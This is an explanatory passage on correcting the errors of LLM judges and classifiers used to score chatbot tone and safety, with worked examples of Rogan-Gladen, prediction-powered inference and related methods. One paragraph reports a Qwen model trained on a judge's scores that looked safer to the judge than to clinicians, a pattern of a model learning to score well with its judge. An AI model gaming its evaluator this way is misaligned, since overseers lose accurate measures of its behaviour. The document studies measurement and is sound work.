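A judge may also favour text like its own. In a separate test, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges mark 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to difficult exam questions, with the correct answers supplied. Nearly all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes were accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that this may be self-preference, since Google made both models. But all the answers came from one model, so Gemini 3.7 Flash could be just as lenient with other models' answers. To test for self-preference in tone ratings, researchers could have judges from several companies rate every company's chatbots, and check whether each judge favours its own company's chatbots more than human readers do.

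### False alarms

Huang and colleagues also used their judge to detect unsafe behaviour by therapy chatbots, such as failing to respond to signs of abuse. Across all categories, the judge flagged 61 of the 71 violations that clinicians had labelled, a sensitivity (or recall) of 0.86. But it raised 129 flags in total, so its precision was only 0.47.

They explain that missing a violation is worse than a false alarm in safety screening. That is a good reason to accept low precision if clinicians will review every flag. It doesn't justify reporting the share of flagged conversations as the share of unsafe ones, which would make violations seem almost twice as common as the clinicians found.

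They also describe violations as rare, but the low precision is mainly due to the judge's high false-positive rate. Clinicians found that the chatbot had failed to address a risk of self-harm or harm to others in 26 of 97 conversations. The judge detected 21 of these and wrongly flagged 31 of the other 71, a specificity of 56%. If such failures occurred in only 1% of conversations and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of the flags would be correct.

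The judge also overstated the effect of training. Huang and colleagues used its scores as the reward when training a small Qwen model. The average violation rate fell from 38% to 13% in the judge's scores, but only to 20% in clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. The clinicians also found a large gain in therapeutic skill. With only 20 conversations before training and 20 after, the difference between 13% and 20% could be due to chance, but we'd expect such a gap when a model learns to score well with a particular judge.

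### How often do researchers check their judges?

Most published studies don't report such checks. Yang and colleagues analyzed research on text generation and found that fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment, according to Vaugrante and Hagendorff.

AI companies also publish automated scores for their own models. Google's model cards, for example, have listed one for tone. If such a score improves from one model to the next, outsiders can't tell whether readers would notice any difference unless they know how the company defined tone, which version of the scoring tool it used and how closely the scores matched people's judgments of both models' responses.

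## How can a study correct for the errors of its measure?

Researchers can correct their scores by having people label a sample of the same responses. The labels show how often the measure is wrong about each model's responses, and a short calculation adjusts the averages for those errors. If the quality being measured is rare, this takes many labels, and the scores may add little to what the labels already show.

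### The validation sample

The sample should come from the responses under study and include some from every model being compared, because a classifier's error rates can be quite different on news comments or another chatbot's text.

Labellers should read the responses in shuffled order, without model names or scores. A labeller who knows that a classifier scored a response 0.9 for toxicity will probably look harder for an insult, and the labels will then repeat some of the classifier's errors. Even with the names hidden, labellers may recognise a model by its style.

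Researchers who have used some labels to pick a threshold or a judge need fresh labels to measure its errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Noisy but Valid* that reusing the old labels will make researchers trust the measure too much, because they picked the one that happened to do well on those labels.

The earlier example of chatbots A and B, each hostile in 1% of responses, can show how many labels a study needs. The classifier detects 80% of the hostile responses. It also wrongly flags 2% of A's non-hostile responses and 4% of B's (specificities of 98% and 96%). In total, it flags 2.8% of A's responses and 4.8% of B's. About 2 points of A's 2.8% are false alarms, and 0.8 points are real hostility.

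If labellers read m harmless responses, the standard error of the specificity q is √(q(1 − q)/m). With 200 harmless responses from A, that is 1 percentage point, which is more than all of the real hostility. For a 95% margin of error of 0.4 points, the study needs

m = 1.96² × 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.004² ≈ 4,700

harmless responses from A. For B, with a specificity of 96%, it needs about 9,200.

Random sampling also finds few hostile responses, only about ten in every 1,000. Researchers can find more by oversampling high scores, as long as they weight the results. Suppose A wrote 100,000 responses and the classifier flagged 2,780 of them. Labellers read 200 of the flagged responses and 800 of the others. Each flagged response in the sample then stands for 13.9 responses, and each unflagged one for 121.5. If the labellers find 58 hostile responses in the first group and 2 in the second, the estimated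 total is

58 × 13.9 + 2 × 121.5 ≈ 1,049

or about 1% of A's responses. Without the weights, 60 hostile responses out of 1,000 would suggest 6%.

Every response must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human labeling. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) makes this the central assumption of its correction method. Lin and colleagues broke this rule in ToxicChat by not reading the lowest-scoring prompts. In the example above, the two hostile responses the classifier missed account for almost a quarter of the estimated total.

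### Correcting the flag rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. It starts from the formula for the observed rate, rearranged as

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence

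The first term is the share that the tool would flag if nothing were hostile. Subtracting it and dividing by the factor in front of prevalence gives

prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the two chatbots, this is

A: (0.028 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.008 / 0.78 ≈ 1.0%

B: (0.048 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.008 / 0.76 ≈ 1.1%

The correction recovers about 1% for both, and the remaining difference comes from rounding the observed rates.

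A correction that uses the wrong error rates can be worse than no correction. If the researchers had saved money by pooling the labels and using the average specificity of 97% for both chatbots, their corrected rates would have been −0.3% for A, which is impossible, and 2.3% for B. The false difference between the chatbots would have grown from 2 points to 2.6.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real data. Two LLM judges marked answers to biology exam questions by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Using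 separate error rates for each model removed the false result but widened the interval to −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. This magnifies errors in the assumed rates in proportion to 1/J, so a weak judge makes them much worse. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference in J between models. When hostility is rare, however, a small difference in J isn't enough to justify pooling. J is 0.78 for A and 0.76 for B, yet pooling still creates a false gap of 2.6 points. For rare qualities, researchers should compare the specificities directly.

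Even with separate error rates, the correction can leave a lot of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. They had GPT-4.1 mini judge the same pairs and used the human votes on a tenth of them to estimate its errors. The correction removed most of the bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

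They also asked whether the judge was worth using, since the same human labels give an estimate on their own. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate better than the one from the labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

### Correcting the average score

Another approach doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average score over all responses and add the average gap between human label and score in the labelled sample:

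estimate = average score of all responses + average of (human label − score) in the sample

Suppose the classifier flags 4.8% of B's 100,000 responses. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 48 and readers call 10 hostile. The average gap between the readers' labels and the classifier's is −3.8 points, so the estimate for all 100,000 responses is 4.8 − 3.8 = 1.0%. The method also works for ratings on a scale, such as warmth from 1 to 7, as long as the readers and the classifier use the same scale.

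The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(variance of the gaps / n + variance of the scores / N)

for n labelled and N unlabelled responses. Since N is usually very large, the width mostly depends on how much the gaps vary. If the tool's errors are consistent, a few labels are enough to correct them. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled responses are random samples of the same kind of text, and that nobody trained the tool on either set.

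If the gaps vary more than the labels themselves do, prediction-powered inference is less precise than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ:

estimate = average label in the sample + λ × (average score of all responses − average score in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the scores. The data determine the best value, which is about 0.29 for chatbot A.

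Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, adds the sampling weights. It first trains a model to predict the human label from the score and any other useful information. Then it gives every response the value

prediction + (label − prediction) / π

where π is the response's chance of selection for labelling. Unlabelled responses just keep their prediction. The average of these values is the estimate. It is correct in large samples even if the predictions are poor, because the labelled responses correct them on average. To avoid testing a prediction on the data that produced it, the method splits the labelled responses into parts and predicts each part from the others.

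We can compare all of these methods on chatbot A, with 1,000 labels and a very large number of unlabelled responses:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, random sample | 0.59 |
| Prediction-powered inference, random sample | 0.46 |
| Labels alone, random sample | 0.31 |
| PPI++, random sample | 0.28 |
| Design-based, with 200 of the 1,000 labels on flagged responses | 0.18 |

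The first two methods do worse than ignoring the classifier because most flags in this example are false alarms, so the classifier adds more noise than information unless the method gives it less weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, which is consistent with the order of the first two methods here.

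The classifier's flags have a correlation of 0.47 with the readers' labels, so PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed here by about 22%, the square of that correlation. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the number of labels this way. It warns that researchers who treat predictions as human labels will plan to collect too few labels.

Oversampling helps much more. A study without the classifier would need about 3,100 random labels to match the last row. For B, the same plan gives a standard error of 0.20 points, so 1,000 labels per chatbot would easily be enough to show that B's apparent excess of 2 points is false. But the 800 unflagged responses from A contain fewer than two hostile ones on average, and about a fifth of such samples would contain none. Finding no missed cases in a sample therefore doesn't show that the classifier misses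 none.

The savings can be even smaller on real data. Egami and colleagues tested their method on 500 texts labelled for toxicity, with Flan-UL2, an open language model, as the imperfect labeller. The model was right only 57% of the time, and its raw labels misstated the share of toxic texts by 34.8 percentage points. Correcting them with 100 human labels removed almost all the bias, but the typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, so the model's labels added almost nothing. On a misinformation task, where the model was right 78% of the time, the error fell from 5.0 to 4.3 points, about the same reduction as 35 extra human labels would give.

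Rogan-Gladen still has one advantage over prediction-powered inference. Lee and colleagues show that if prevalence differs between the labelled sample and the new responses, prediction-powered inference is biased but Rogan-Gladen is not, provided that sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. Prevalence would differ, for example, if a company labelled its sample last year, when its chatbot was hostile more often. Constant sensitivity and specificity is a strong assumption for tone, since a new version of a chatbot may apologise more or quote users more often. Labelling a sample of the new responses avoids the problem.

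### Scores in a regression

Many studies report average scores and also test what predicts them, such as whether users who mention their ethnicity get ruder responses. Errors in the measure can then make two things look related when they aren't.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, showed how a classifier's errors can bias a study's results, using 448,000 news comments from the Civil Comments data. Perspective's labels matched the human labels on 92% of the comments and had an F1 score of 0.79, which most researchers would accept. But Perspective was somewhat more likely to wrongly flag comments that mentioned a racial or ethnic identity. When they used Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, other things being equal. This relationship disappeared when they used the human labels.

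They also reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported figures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors. An F1 score is useful, but it doesn't show whether the errors are related to the variables in the study.

Measurement errors can bias a regression's estimates in any direction when there are several explanatory variables, or when the errors depend on one of the variables. Many researchers believe that these errors can only hide relationships, which is true in the simplest case, a linear regression with one explanatory variable and purely random errors.

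TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared four corrections in simulations. Only theirs worked both when the classifier measured the cause and when it measured the outcome, with either random or systematic errors. Their correction models the classifier's errors together with the relationship under study, so it depends on getting that model right. Design-based supervised learning avoids this by relying on known sampling probabilities, but it works only when the classifier measures the outcome. It would suit a study of what makes responses hostile, but not one of whether hostile responses make users leave.

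### Methods from 2026 for imperfect judges

Three papers from 2026 deal with cases where labels are scarce or the judge's error rates are uncertain.

Feng and colleagues test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Suppose a company wants to show that chatbot A is hostile in less than 2% of its responses. At exactly 2%, the classifier would flag

0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.56%

of them. The observed rate therefore has to be below 3.56% by a margin that allows for chance and for uncertainty in the error rates. With 1,000 random labels and a 5% risk of wrongly approving the chatbot, the limit falls to about 2.7%. A's observed rate of 2.8% narrowly fails. A test based on the labels alone would pass A, because 10 hostile responses out of 1,000 is well below that test's limit of about 1.3%.

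Feng and colleagues give a formula for when the judge helps, and by that formula, too, this classifier isn't good enough. Their experiments used Jigsaw's toxic comments, another collection of hate speech, and responses by Alpaca, an early chatbot. Their test did better than human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but tests built on prediction-powered inference usually did better still. They say their control of false approvals is guaranteed, but the theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. With ten hostile responses in the sample, that term may not be small, and they acknowledge that the method can be imprecise for rare failures.

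Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the prevalence and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a plausible range. For example, if the judge flagged eight of ten hostile responses in the sample, the method would restrict the judge's sensitivity to between about 60% and 88%. The restriction makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias if the true value lies outside the range.

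On Jigsaw's comments, the method estimated how often a small model misclassified comments, not how many comments were toxic. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. A version that divides the texts by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to 23%. For the share of Alpaca's responses that were unsafe, the two versions reduced the error by about 9% and over 30%, respectively. If most of the error is random, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more. That helps a small study, but the study still needs labels.

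At 1% prevalence, an error in the assumed false alarm rate (1 − specificity) biases the prevalence estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give a range instead of a single estimate. If the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity is at least b, then

(observed rate + b − 1) / b ≤ prevalence ≤ observed rate / a

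For chatbot A, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.98, the range is 0.8% to 3.5%. For B, it is 0.8% to 6%. The ranges overlap, so they don't show that B is more hostile. The ranges are wide because the method treats the error rates as worst cases, and the tool's actual error rates might be lower.

Their toxicity example has 1,000 texts, of which experts judged 65% toxic. Three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, labelled the same texts:

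| Information used | Range for the share of toxic texts |
|---|---|
| Each model's labels and measured error rates | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| The same, allowing for uncertainty in the error rates | 46.8% to 74.4% |
| Only the number of models that called each text toxic | 34.8% to 73.1% |

Counting votes nearly doubles the width of the range, because it gives GPT-4 the same weight as the much less accurate Claude 2. Researchers who use several judges should therefore store each judge's answer.

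Without any human labels or other evidence about accuracy, the range is 0% to 100%, however many models agree.

### What the labels cannot settle

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, and at low prevalence even small labelling errors matter. In the toxicity example, three human annotators also labelled the texts, and the most cautious of them labelled as toxic 7.1% of the texts that the experts considered harmless. If one person labelled A's responses with the same error rates, about 7.8% would appear hostile, and even a perfect correction would give that figure. If three such people made independent errors and the study used their majority vote, they would still mislabel 1.4% of harmless responses. Ordinary chatbot responses are probably easier to judge than those texts, but it makes sense to have several people check every response that someone labels hostile.

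Adding more labellers won't help if readers really disagree. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed rule settles their differences, and Feng and colleagues leave disagreement about subjective qualities to future work. If younger readers find 4% of A's responses hostile and older readers find 1%, the corrected figure will depend on which readers the researchers recruit as labellers.

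Correction also cannot fix a poor definition. If the labellers count quoted insults, as in the refusal about Dana, even a perfect correction will estimate how often responses contain insulting words rather than how often they are hostile towards users.
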